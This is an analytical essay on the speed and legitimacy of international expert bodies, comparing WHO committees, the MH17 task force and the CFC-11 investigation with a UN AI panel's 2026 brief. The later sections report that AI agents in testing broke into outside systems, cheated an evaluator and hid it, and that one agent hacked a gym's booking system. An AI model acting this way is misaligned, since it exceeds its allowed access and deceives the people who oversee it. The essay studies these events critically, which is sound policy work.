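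The decision was within his powers and easy to defend. The disease was spreading quickly in a new way, and the published statement set out the arguments on both sides, so governments could see what he had rejected. If the committee had been required to produce a consensus text, he would have had to wait for it or overrule a group that appeared united. Cases later fell, but this doesn't prove that he was right, because vaccination, immunity and changes in behaviour could all have contributed with or without a declaration.

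The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention declared a continental emergency on 13 August 2024, a day before WHO declared its own. *From PHEIC to PHECs* presents the African procedure as a way for the continent to rely less on WHO's judgment.

It is harder to say whether WHO should have acted sooner. Mpox occurs every year in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so the November 2023 notice alone did not indicate an international emergency. But by August 2024 the country had reported more than 15,000 cases that year. The rules require only a risk to other countries, yet WHO convened the committee after the virus had crossed several borders. If the committee meets only after a disease has spread internationally, it does little for the country where the outbreak started.

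### Flight MH17 and the banned gas

A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014 and killed all 298 people on board. ICAO knew at once. It wrote to its member states on 24 July and agreed with aviation industry groups on 29 July to set up a task force. The task force met on 14 and 15 August and again on 25 and 26 August. At the second meeting, it agreed on a programme of 12 work packages, and ICAO (2014) announced two immediate projects. One would make better use of existing notices to pilots, and the other would test a central system for sharing information about conflict zones.

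The chair, David McMillan of the Flight Safety Foundation, saved time by writing the report on his own responsibility. ICAO's *Report from the Senior-Level Task Force on Risks to Civil Aviation* (2014) records that the text "does not commit the members", some of whom disagreed about how much ICAO's guidance needed to change. A chair's report suits a group that wants to publish within two weeks, as long as it mentions any disagreements among members. But governments can ignore it more easily because none of them has agreed to it.

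The narrow mandate probably helped too, because the task force had to work out how states and airlines could share warnings, not who had fired the missile. Officials from both Russia and Ukraine attended.

The group produced its programme in 40 days, but its proposals then had to wait for a conference of ICAO's member states. The third meeting ended on 2 December 2014, and ICAO sent the results to the conference, which opened on 2 February 2015, 200 days after the crash.

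Experts under the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, had to wait for a formal decision by its members before they could start work on CFC-11. The treaty had banned production of this gas, once common in insulating foam, because it damages the ozone layer. Emissions had risen unexpectedly since 2012, according to UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3*, but scientists did not publish the finding until May 2018. In July a working group of the treaty's members agreed to "definitively quantify, locate and halt these emissions" (IISD, 2018). Only the annual Meeting of the Parties could adopt the decision, and it did so on 9 November.

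The parties asked two existing panels for a scientific investigation (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, 2018). The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) set up a task force, which issued a preliminary report in May 2019, and TEAP published the final report that September (TEAP, 2019). The Scientific Assessment Panel's full account, *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), appeared about three years after the original discovery.

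Meanwhile, investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had traced the likely source to illegal production and use in China's foam industry. In November, EIA's *Montreal Protocol takes steps to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs* praised the parties' sense of urgency. If the treaty's secretariat had had the right to commission the panels in July, the panels could have started almost four months earlier. That is still a short time compared with the six years that passed before anyone published the problem. A year later, in UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/3*, the parties turned to the treaty's own processes for implementation and enforcement.

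### How consistently the committees applied their criteria

To count as an emergency under WHO's rules, an event must be extraordinary, endanger other countries through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated international response. *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) examined how WHO's Emergency Committees used these three conditions. It covered the official statements from 66 meetings on nine outbreaks between 2009 and early 2020, noting which conditions each statement mentioned and how it justified them. A third of the meetings were about polio.

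The researchers found that committees often gave vague reasons or treated similar facts differently.

| Subject | In some outbreaks | In others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaps in knowledge | Helped make influenza and Zika extraordinary | Statements on MERS and COVID-19, also caused by new viruses, never called the event extraordinary |
| The annual pilgrimage to Mecca | Counted as a risk that polio would spread | Did not count as a reason for MERS |
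| International coordination | A need for it was enough for influenza, polio and Ebola in West Africa | In the Congo in 2018, a good existing response was a reason not to declare |

This can cause delays, as in the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo. In June 2019 the committee described the event as extraordinary, acknowledged that it had spread to Uganda and asked other countries for more money, but concluded that it did not meet all three conditions. WHO declared an emergency 33 days later, after a case in the city of Goma. The committee also wanted the world to "take notice", although that is not one of the conditions.

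The 2025 study extended the analysis to 101 statements, up to November 2023, and found the same inconsistency but better explanations. The average statement had grown from 1,020 words before COVID-19 to 2,992 since. In 2022 the mpox committee became the first to discuss all three conditions clearly and in detail, though it did not do so when the emergency ended.

Both studies depend on how researchers read short official texts. Mullen and colleagues concluded that the 2009 influenza committee had considered the event extraordinary, while the later study found no explicit mention of this in the declaration. The first statement was only 217 words long, so both readings are possible. In the later study, one researcher did all the initial coding. Neither team had the committees' internal records, and the committees' reasoning may have been more consistent than their written statements suggest.

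But governments also have to rely on the published statement. Mullen and colleagues recommend that each statement list the three conditions and give the evidence for and against each. They also recommend training members in the rules and adding legal experts, which the committees had lacked. An AI group could use a one-page form with its own criteria, which would take an hour to complete and make it easier to explain why two similar incidents led to different advice.

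### What speed achieved

In 2009 speed helped where WHO had supplies ready. At the end of April it began sending out three million doses of an antiviral drug, which reached Mexico and 71 low-income countries within a month. The vaccine took five months, and a committee could not have sped up its growth in chicken eggs. On 27 April, two days after its first meeting, the committee advised that containment was no longer possible.

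Governments also ignored some of its advice. WHO recommended against travel restrictions, but some countries advised their citizens not to visit North America, stopped importing American pork or quarantined North Americans who might never have met an infected person. According to Hardiman, several withdrew or changed such measures after WHO contacted them. The review committee considered the lack of enforceable sanctions the rules' most important structural weakness. Opinio Juris' *COVID-19 Symposium* (2020) also notes that states had not complied with the recommendations in past emergencies.

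In 2020, government inaction was a greater problem than the delay in declaring an emergency. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at governments' request, reported in May 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency at the first committee meeting on 22 January. But the panel also found that after the declaration too many governments waited to see what would happen, and it called February 2020 a lost month. Many acted only after WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March, 41 days after declaring an emergency. An earlier declaration would have given governments another week, but many would probably not have used it.

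Unlike the emergency declaration, the word "pandemic" had no special legal force at the time. Governments seem to have responded to rising deaths in Italy and to a word they understood. A standing body can agree with governments beforehand on two or three things they will do once a warning arrives, though it can't create the same alarm by improving its procedure. In an AI incident, governments might, for example, check whether their own agencies use the affected system and name an official to receive updates.

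Global CFC-11 emissions fell sharply in 2019, before the panels had finished reporting. The original scientific paper, the campaigners' investigation and Chinese enforcement probably deserve more credit for this than the panels do. The panels' main contribution was to work out how much gas had escaped and where it might have come from, though as late as July 2021 EIA (2021) was complaining that the exact scale remained unknown. Slow expert work can still be valuable, because the treaty's members need such figures to predict when the ozone layer will recover.

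The MH17 task force quickly identified the right problem in 2014 and produced an agreed list of tasks when airlines and governments badly wanted one. States still decided whether to close their airspace and airlines still decided where to fly, so the group's advice could not force a government to close its airspace. In January 2020, Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq. Iran had not closed its airspace, and airlines were still using it.

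### What seven cases cannot show

Seven cases are too few to show that faster groups get better results, and the cases differ in almost every way that matters. Five concern disease, and in four of those five, WHO convened the committee when the outbreak was already spreading fast. If quick meetings seem to go with bad outcomes, or slow ones with mild outcomes, the speed of the outbreak may explain both the timing of the meeting and the outcome.

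The cases in this section are well known, and all led to a group or a request for expert work. They leave out events that WHO assessed without convening anyone, although a sensible decision not to convene is also a success. They also leave out MERS, a respiratory disease on which a committee met ten times between 2013 and 2015 without recommending that WHO declare an emergency. WHO had received the first report about 290 days before the committee first met. Adding MERS would make the record look slower, but would not show that the delay did harm.

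No one can test whether a committee meeting in April would have changed the course of the West African Ebola outbreak. The best available substitute is to compare what officials knew on each date with what they did, as reviewers have done for influenza and COVID-19. This comparison is still subject to hindsight bias, because reviewers know which warning turned out to matter.

The task force on MH17 consisted mostly of officials and industry representatives, so its speed is weak evidence of how quickly independent experts would agree. The health committees' speed is a poor guide to how long an AI group would need to gather its evidence, because most of the committees had to answer a yes-or-no question using facts that WHO's staff had prepared. An AI group that had to explain why a model escaped its test environment would probably take longer to produce its first output.

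### Timing the steps in an exercise

A standing body doesn't have to wait for an accident to find out how slow it is. It can run an exercise, a rehearsal with an invented event, and record the time of each step:

1. An outside organiser sends the body a realistic report on a date that nobody there knows in advance.
2. The organiser notes when an official reads the report, when the convening authority decides, and when enough members have accepted.
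3. People playing the company and its home government ask for more time and release documents in stages.
4. The members question them, and the organiser notes when the first useful document arrives and when the group finishes its first note.
5. The body repeats the exercise with a different event, at least once during a holiday.

Holding an exercise during a holiday matters because WHO learned of COVID-19 on New Year's Eve, and MH17 crashed in the middle of the northern summer. UNODA's annual test of its roster measures who responds, but not how long an official takes to decide to call the experts. The exercise has to be timed from the report of an incident. Timing it from the order to convene would have made WHO look ready for Ebola in 2014, because it could organise a meeting in a day.

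Exercises can also help determine how many people to invite. Suppose a group needs nine members to start and each expert has an 80% chance of being free within a day. If the body invites 12 experts, it has about a 79% chance of getting at least nine. If it invites 15, the chance rises to 98%. This calculation assumes that each expert's availability is independent of the others'. A real test would reveal whether that assumption is wrong, for example because half of them are at the same conference.

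Even if a body meets its deadline in ten exercises out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Short, cheap monthly tests would therefore be more informative about availability than one elaborate rehearsal a year, though the rehearsal is still useful for testing whether members can agree on a text.

Political reluctance is the hardest part to simulate. An official in an exercise knows that a declaration will not close a border or cut a company's value by billions. The organiser can make the decision more realistic by involving real ambassadors and company executives, and by requiring the official to log a reason for each day of delay. The body should keep the same log during real events, including those for which it decides not to convene a group. After a few years it could compare the logs to see how much longer its officials hesitate when the consequences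 are real.

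## The UN AI panel's brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing gained access to outside systems without being instructed to. They got into parts of Hugging Face's systems, exchanged messages between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, no human directed the individual steps. Legit.ng's *As AI agents evolve, UN panel calls for stronger safety measures* reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

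The panel's brief on these events is the first full test of how a standing international AI body responds to an incident between sessions. The panel had little practice. Its members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs on 3 March, according to the United Nations, and first met in person in Madrid in April. They launched their preliminary report on 1 July, 20 days before OpenAI's announcement.

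### 67, 62 or 26 days

| Date in 2026 | What became public | Days until the brief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an AI agent system it could not identify | 67 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible | 62 |
| 5 August | OpenAI presented a timeline at Black Hat, a security conference | 47 |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, and METR published its investigation | 26 |
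| 21 September | The panel published its brief | 0 |

The 62-day figure is the fairest measure of the panel's speed, because no outside panel could have known that OpenAI was responsible before the company itself was certain, shortly before 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI found out when it asked for its Hugging Face credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

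The 26-day figure measures how long the panel had the main evidence. The brief draws on METR's investigation, so the panel must have written or revised at least part of the brief after 26 August.

Waiting for that evidence probably made the brief more accurate. Investigators first thought the agents had broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to a difficult test. They later found that the agents had obtained the answers within hours and then worked to conceal how, according to Arab News' *Why has the AI race reached the UN Security Council?*. A brief published in July would probably have given the wrong motive, and concealment became one of the panel's main concerns.

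### Who decided, and who wrote it

Neither the panel's web page for the brief nor its press release gives the date the panel decided to write it, names the drafters, or mentions a working group or reviewers. The press release quotes Bengio and another member, Qinghua Lu, but does not identify either as an author.

Without the date of the decision, outsiders cannot tell from the public dates how much of the 62 days the panel spent deciding and how much it spent writing. If the members agreed on 22 July and then spent two months on the text, they need a quicker way of drafting. If they agreed in late August and finished in under four weeks, the drafting was fast and they need a better trigger.

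The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had planned to write briefs before it knew of the incident. It announced in July, when it released its preliminary report, that it would issue thematic briefs as AI evolved. The panel doesn't explicitly explain on its page why it chose this incident, but it calls it "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of one route to loss of control. It had other incidents to choose from. By 5 August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all reported agents getting into real systems or attempting cyberattacks, according to Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*. The OpenAI case had the fullest public record, which would have been a good reason to choose it. Saying so would have helped the panel answer critics who asked why it started there.

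The panel's members include employees of Microsoft, which has invested in OpenAI, and of two of OpenAI's competitors. Neither the page nor the press release states whether these members recused themselves or helped write the brief. According to the press release, the UN secretariat provides logistical help and "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", so UN staff may have contributed research. That would be normal, but readers can't tell how much they did. The findings didn't need UN approval, which protects the panel from political editing but doesn't replace review by scientists who had no part in the drafting.

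The panel could fix most of this by opening the next version with half a page that gives the date of the decision and names the drafters, the reviewers and anyone who stepped aside.

### Three people on site for six days

Of the panel's main sources, Hugging Face could describe what happened on its own machines but not inside OpenAI. OpenAI worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its account, but it controlled what it published. The main complaint in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was that OpenAI's report quoted essentially none of the models' reasoning, whereas METR's report did quote it.

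Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days on what METR called a "brief independent investigation". *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026) summarises their report. OpenAI made redactions, and METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, these removed nothing important to its conclusions. Other investigators should make a similar statement, but it covers only what OpenAI took out of the report, not records that the investigators never saw.

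The panel's most disputed finding is that the agents broke rules they had recognised. It depends on what the agents wrote while they worked. OpenAI's report left those writings out, so the panel probably relied mostly on METR's extracts. A brief addressed to the whole UN therefore rests to a large extent on six days' work by three people. They were well qualified, and nobody else had comparable access, but a second team might have picked different extracts or read them differently.

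Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* had criticised the panel for relying on developers' evidence after warning that developers assess their own systems. The brief did better because two of its main sources came from outside OpenAI. The panel could also have sent written questions to both companies and published the replies.

### What the panel concluded

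The brief's central argument is that misalignment differs from incompetence, according to passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. An ordinary AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and making it more competent usually helps. A misaligned system takes coordinated actions towards a goal the user does not want, so improving its planning can make the problem worse by helping it pursue that goal more effectively. The panel regards the breach as a documented example of misalignment because the agents pursued a goal of cheating that OpenAI had not assigned them, and sought internet access along the way.

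The brief also explains how training can produce such goals. Developers reward an agent for high scores, so it may learn to get them without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. It may also learn to interfere with the scoring itself, which they call reward tampering.

OpenAI's safeguards failed in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The panel concluded that developers need to combine several layers of safeguards, since neither alignment nor technical controls are known to work perfectly. It added that the effects of a failure can spread to other companies and countries, each of which sees too few incidents to spot every new pattern alone. This supports some form of shared incident reporting, although the panel presents it only as an option.

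The panel did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. It noted that some experts consider human extinction plausible while others think it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. It was right not to offer a number, because one company's tests of models with reduced safeguards cannot provide a basis for one. The panel also did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring. It wrote that stopping this incident does not show that humans will keep control of more capable agents, which is true, although no single incident could show that.

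The press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), was less careful. It said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a claim about the whole industry. The incident supports a narrower claim, that several safeguards failed together in one company's tests and that other developers had found similar break-ins by their own models.

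The brief discusses liability and insurance as well as practices from fields such as aviation. It presents these as options rather than recommendations because the panel's mandate is non-prescriptive, but the news coverage left out that distinction. UN News and Legit.ng both ran headlines describing the panel as calling for stronger safeguards. This was partly understandable, because the press release quotes Lu as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". A government seeking to accuse the panel of exceeding its mandate would find more evidence in the press release than in the brief's list of options. Whoever checks the brief for policy demands should therefore check the press release too.

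### An advance unedited version

UN bodies use the label "advance unedited version" for a text released before editors and translators have finished. The brief is therefore the panel's published assessment rather than a draft for comment, but its wording may still change. The panel promised to post updated versions at the same address and keep the earlier ones listed, so citations should give the version and date. At the end of September, only version 1 was on the page, and the panel's list of publications included no second brief.

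The web page gives the brief's title in two forms, and the press release prints one sentence of Lu's quotation twice. These small errors don't affect the findings, but they suggest that the panel was working close to its deadline.

The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, named in the brief's subtitle as its source of evidence, turned out to be one of many, so a second version would have much to add. According to Mowshowitz in *What Also Happened*, OpenAI later notified dozens of third parties whose security controls its models might have bypassed or whose services they might have affected. Another OpenAI model escaped its test environment on 20 September, the day before the panel published the brief.

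### Loss of control or a security lapse?

Some experts had objected since July to describing the incident as an escape. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called the rhetoric "very overblown" in Mother Jones' *OpenAI hacking fiasco exposes "deeply insufficient" system to protect the public* (2026). She said OpenAI had removed safeguards for the test, and the system did the kind of thing the test was meant to measure, though through a different channel. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, attributed the incident to a faulty reward function on an assigned task. In a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she wrote that talk of "rogue" AI and lost control led to groupthink. Some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended, according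 to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. After the brief appeared, Tucker and colleagues made the same argument against the panel, writing that a developer should expect harmful shortcuts if it gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few rules.

The panel had anticipated part of this. In its press release, it calls neglected cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson", then argues that the training is the graver concern. Its main evidence is that the agents identified their actions as unauthorised in their written reasoning, but carried them out anyway and tried to hide them. In the Spanish translation in Cooperativa's *ONU alerta* (2026), the panel calls this conduct "malicious".

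This is good evidence against a simple misunderstanding, because agents that didn't recognise the limits would have had no reason to describe their actions as unauthorised. It is weaker evidence against bad incentives, because if an evaluator fails the agents it catches cheating, those that hide it score higher, and training on such tests will reward concealment as well as cheating. Khlaaf's faulty reward function and the panel's misaligned goal may well be two descriptions of the same process.

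They still differ on how much good security can achieve. If the problem is mainly a badly designed test, a stronger test environment and tasks that can be completed should largely solve it. The panel doubts this will be enough once agents can understand the safeguards and plan around them.

The other incidents of 2026 provide little evidence for deciding between them. The UK's AI Security Institute reported autonomy and deception "without specific prompting", which favours the panel. But Anthropic's and Meta's incidents also occurred in cybersecurity tests, so they can't show how agents behave in ordinary work. Anadolu describes one everyday case, in which an Australian man reportedly asked an agent to get him into a full Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation to move him up the waiting list. Governments would learn more from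 a larger collection of such cases than from another hacking test.

Tucker and colleagues also objected to describing software as if it had a mind. The brief explains that words such as "seek" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply humanlike minds. But elsewhere it compares the agents' reasoning to a pattern from human psychology and reports that some of them "willingly" risked getting no reward in order to benefit the group. The panel could have avoided the argument about motives by reporting that some agents took actions likely to lower their own scores and help other agents.

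The brief's wording could also have legal consequences. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer et al., 2026) lists inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. It warns that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour and neglect management's decisions may build the company's defence for it. In one sentence, the brief attributes a software failure to "agent activity". The panel did attribute the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training and access, but it put this in a note on terminology. A second version could give those choices their own section, including OpenAI staff's decision to let the evaluation continue after an alarm on 27 June.

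The brief notes that liability raises difficult questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one company to cover. Tucker and colleagues reply that liability for corporate misconduct already gives governments enough grounds to act. Both points can be right. Existing law may be enough for Hugging Face, because its losses are limited and there is an obvious company to sue, but it would be much less useful after an accident that caused more damage than the developer could pay for.

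Experts remained divided in the following weeks. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that the science-fiction scenario of uncontrollable AI had not happened and that companies gain from hyping their systems. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, saw "significant loss of control events" because the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reported his remarks in November and used the panel's definition to explain the term. By that definition, OpenAI arguably lost control for a while because it failed to constrain its agents, but people eventually stopped them.

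### The week in New York

Secretary-General António Guterres had made AI a central theme of the Assembly before the brief came out. On 16 September he named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). On 21 September he welcomed the brief and the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. He also encouraged outside experts, including those at leading AI companies and safety institutes, to engage with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). This appeal would have been more useful in late July, when the panel could still have used the experts' input in the first version.

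The next day Guterres opened the Assembly's general debate. He cited the panel among the UN's existing initiatives and called for an international framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*. President Trump, speaking the same day, rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. He argued that the United States was well ahead of China and that he would not stifle the technology's growth. The United States had already voted against the panel's appointment in February, so the brief is unlikely to have caused his position. But the United States is also the country best placed to compel OpenAI to hand over evidence. The panel could write its brief without American support because OpenAI had chosen to publish its findings and give METR access. It would have had far less to assess if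 the company had been less forthcoming.

On 23 September the UN Security Council discussed AI at a meeting called by France, which held the presidency. Four invited experts spoke first: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Altman said that OpenAI had already slowed some work and could do so again, and he proposed common standards for measuring capabilities and reporting incidents. FrenchWeb's *À l’ONU, les patrons de l’IA prennent place à la table* reported that Amodei offered to give outside evaluators the kind of access to Anthropic that a food inspector has. Adnkronos' *L’AI irrompe al Consiglio di sicurezza* reported that Delangue warned more about concentrating powerful AI in a few hands than about the power of AI itself. Britain said that governments cannot outsource the protection of their citizens to private companies.

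Latvia suggested an informal group of experts to deepen the Council's work on AI. Such a group might duplicate the panel's work on civilian incidents, but it could cover military AI, which the panel may not. Greece cautioned that the Council should not take over from the bodies that write technical rules.

Bengio went much further than the brief, which the panel he co-chaired had released two days earlier without recommendations. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he called the dangers "real and imminent" and urged licences for frontier AI and compulsory liability insurance. He was entitled to do so, since the panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and the published speech doesn't mention the panel. But few ambassadors will have distinguished his views from the panel's. Next time, the panel could send a different member to present its findings, or the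 co-chair could begin by stating that he speaks only for himself.

As a result, the brief reached the most senior audience the UN has, although nobody had a duty to receive it or reply. The press release describes thematic briefs as a way to inform the Global Dialogue, which will next meet 224 days after the brief's publication. The brief's influence that week is hard to isolate because Guterres had already chosen his theme and the heads of several AI companies had been calling for a slowdown.

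### How much the calendar explains

The panel acknowledged that it chose the timing deliberately. It said in its press release that it was publishing the advance unedited version "as world leaders gather in New York", and it made members available for interviews that week.

The incident did not require the panel to publish on 21 September. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion in July, OpenAI had deactivated the research model by 28 July, and no government is known to have been waiting for the panel before making a decision. If the panel had set its timetable around the incident alone, it might have published a short note in August on what was known and disputed, followed by an edited brief in October. The note would have given governments something to read during the first weeks, when the public accounts were changing most.

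The Assembly's high-level week explains the choice of day and probably the lack of editing. It is less clear whether the week delayed the brief or hurried it. The panel may have had the text ready on 10 September and held it back for a better audience, or it may still have been working on it on 18 September and perhaps skipped a round of review to meet the deadline. The panel could resolve this by publishing the dates of its drafts.

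In 2026, high-level week, which takes place every September, gave the panel a deadline two months after the incident. If an accident happened in December, the panel would have no such gathering to aim for, and its members would have to set their own deadline because its mandate and procedures do not include one.

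## Does speed cost legitimacy?

The usual argument against rapid-response groups has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To act within days, a standing body has to rely on a small group.
2. A small group represents fewer of the people affected.
3. Less representation means less legitimacy.
4. Speed therefore costs legitimacy.

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about scientific reports on AI in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. Their paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, grew out of an expert workshop in July 2024. They concluded that worldwide political support depends on including many different parties, which slows the work, so no single institution can do everything.

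If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. Each of them is only partly true.

### How small the group has to be

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is good evidence for the first premise. Representatives of 195 governments approve its summaries line by line, and the whole process typically takes five to seven years, according to Pouget and colleagues. That process would be too slow for an incident group.

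But many governments can take part in a much faster process if they don't have to approve the text. The British government commissioned the first international report on the safety of advanced AI in November 2023, and its writers presented an interim version in May 2024. In those six months, representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment on drafts and record dissenting views, while the chair kept full editorial control. The climate reports cover far more material, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that approval takes much more time than consultation.

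In most of the past cases, the longest delay also came before the first meeting, when the number of members made no difference. For example, WHO would not have held its first Ebola meeting sooner if it had invited fewer people.

Adding people to write the text slows a group, but adding people who supply evidence, suggest questions or comment on a draft slows it much less. Comments still take time, because somebody has to read and answer them, and a short comment period favours governments with large staffs.

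### Seats and viewpoints

Even with 40 members, the UN AI panel leaves more than 150 UN member states without a national on it, and none of its members speaks for a government. A group of 12 would shrink a sample that is already small. Who chooses the questions greatly affects whether the work reflects the concerns of people outside the group.

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) describes a case from southwest Nebraska, where farmers depend on groundwater. Farmers and water managers chose the questions, such as what would happen if pumping were capped or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Government and university scientists built the computer model that answered them, using measurements from local wells. The farmers did not have to help build the model to get answers they could use.

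An AI group could work similarly. If a model ignores its instructions, specialists in AI agents will want to know why, but hospital staff will want to know which of their systems to disconnect that night. If the staff can ask this on the first day, the group doesn't need a member from every hospital system in the world.

However, the work in Nebraska began in the 1970s, so the people involved had decades to build trust. In the first week after an AI incident, nobody may know who the victims are, and victims in poor countries may have no organisation to speak for them. Good questions also don't fully make up for a lack of seats for the people affected. In the early years of the IPCC, participants from developing countries objected that the assessment lacked scientists and perspectives from the developing world.

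### What can make up for less representation

Representation is only one source of legitimacy, so less representation might be acceptable if the process and results are good. In her work on the EU, Schmidt argues that representation, process and results may compete, so that improving one weakens the others, or may reinforce one another in a "virtuous circle". Both can happen in an urgent group. Hearing the victims first would improve representation and probably the findings, whereas adding 20 government delegates to the drafting would improve representation but delay the findings.

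Schmidt (2019) argues in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* that a good process is indispensable but no substitute for representation or results. An urgent group has the further problem that, two weeks after an incident, nobody can yet tell whether its first finding is correct. Governments can judge only the group's members, its procedure and the record of the body that convened it. A convening body that has handled several incidents well can therefore reasonably ask for more trust in the next one.

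Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, ask when an international institution deserves support. They reject the view that the consent of states is enough, since many governments are undemocratic and violate their own citizens' rights. They also reject the demand for worldwide democracy, which is not available at present. They propose three tests instead:

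- The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights.
- No feasible alternative would provide significantly greater benefits.
- Its conduct must broadly match its stated procedures and goals.

Buchanan and Keohane also treat the continuing consent of democratic states as normally necessary for legitimacy. An institution's claim to support is stronger the more of the tests it passes and the more fully it passes them. They would ask less of an institution that provides very valuable benefits when the alternatives are poor.

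The test of alternatives favours a small group at first. In the week after an incident, the alternative to a group of 12 experts is the company's own account or no account at all. Six months later, a broader assessment may be feasible, and governments have less reason to settle for a narrow one. The test of conduct requires published procedures. Outsiders can't fully apply it to the UN AI panel's first brief because the panel did not disclose who drafted or reviewed it.

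Buchanan and Keohane were writing about institutions that make rules and attach consequences to breaking them. An advisory group asks only that governments read a finding and consider it seriously before they know whether they will like it. It therefore seems fair to hold such a group to a lower standard, though one that failed the test of conduct would still struggle to get governments to consider its findings.

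Cash and colleagues studied which advice people use in water management, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and fisheries. They found that, to be used, advice has to be relevant to a decision, scientifically credible and legitimate. They call advice legitimate when people see the process as fair and believe that it took their concerns into account, which is closest to input and process legitimacy. They also found that improving one of the three qualities can damage another. For example, involving officials makes the experts more likely to answer useful questions, but it can also make the science look political.

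They also found that advice needs a minimum of each quality, so even highly credible and relevant advice can fail if people consider the process unfair. The same three qualities are central to the team's later article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). That article drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, which applies its ideas to eruption warnings. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* also uses the three qualities to study WHO's advisory committees. But Cash and colleagues don't say where the minimums lie, and they admit they have no formula for balancing the three. Most of their cases also concern problems that develop over years, so the minimums may be different in an emergency.

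Advice that arrives after a decision is no longer relevant to it, so a slow, fully representative report can fail as completely as a quick one that nobody trusts. The original argument covers the drawbacks of speed but omits this drawback of delay.

Buchanan and Keohane allow strength in one respect to make up for some weakness in another, while Cash and colleagues doubt that this works once a quality falls below its minimum. Both can be right, because a group may deserve a hearing and still not get one. Speed does reduce legitimacy, but usually by a tolerable amount. The loss becomes too great when an important audience stops listening, which is most likely when a finding would cost that audience a lot of money or when nobody from its region took part.

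### When emergency authority becomes permanent

A more serious worry is that powers gained in an emergency may outlast it. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) examines how international organisations gain power in a crisis. An organisation argues that the emergency leaves it no choice, and takes steps that would normally need another body's approval or that infringe the rights of states or individuals. After the crisis, those who gained power want to keep it, while those who lost out want to reverse the change.

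The side that wants to keep the power has several advantages. The most powerful states have usually supported or at least tolerated the measures. Reversing a decision often takes unanimity or a very large majority. Because international law develops partly through practice, a step that states accept once becomes a precedent for the next crisis.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which imposed permanent counter-terrorism duties on all states. Many of these duties came from a treaty that most states had not ratified. In 2004 the Council again imposed duties on all states, this time to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Brazil, India, Pakistan and others objected that the Council had no right to legislate for the world, but it went ahead. When the Council legislated this way again in 2014, hardly anyone outside universities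 complained.

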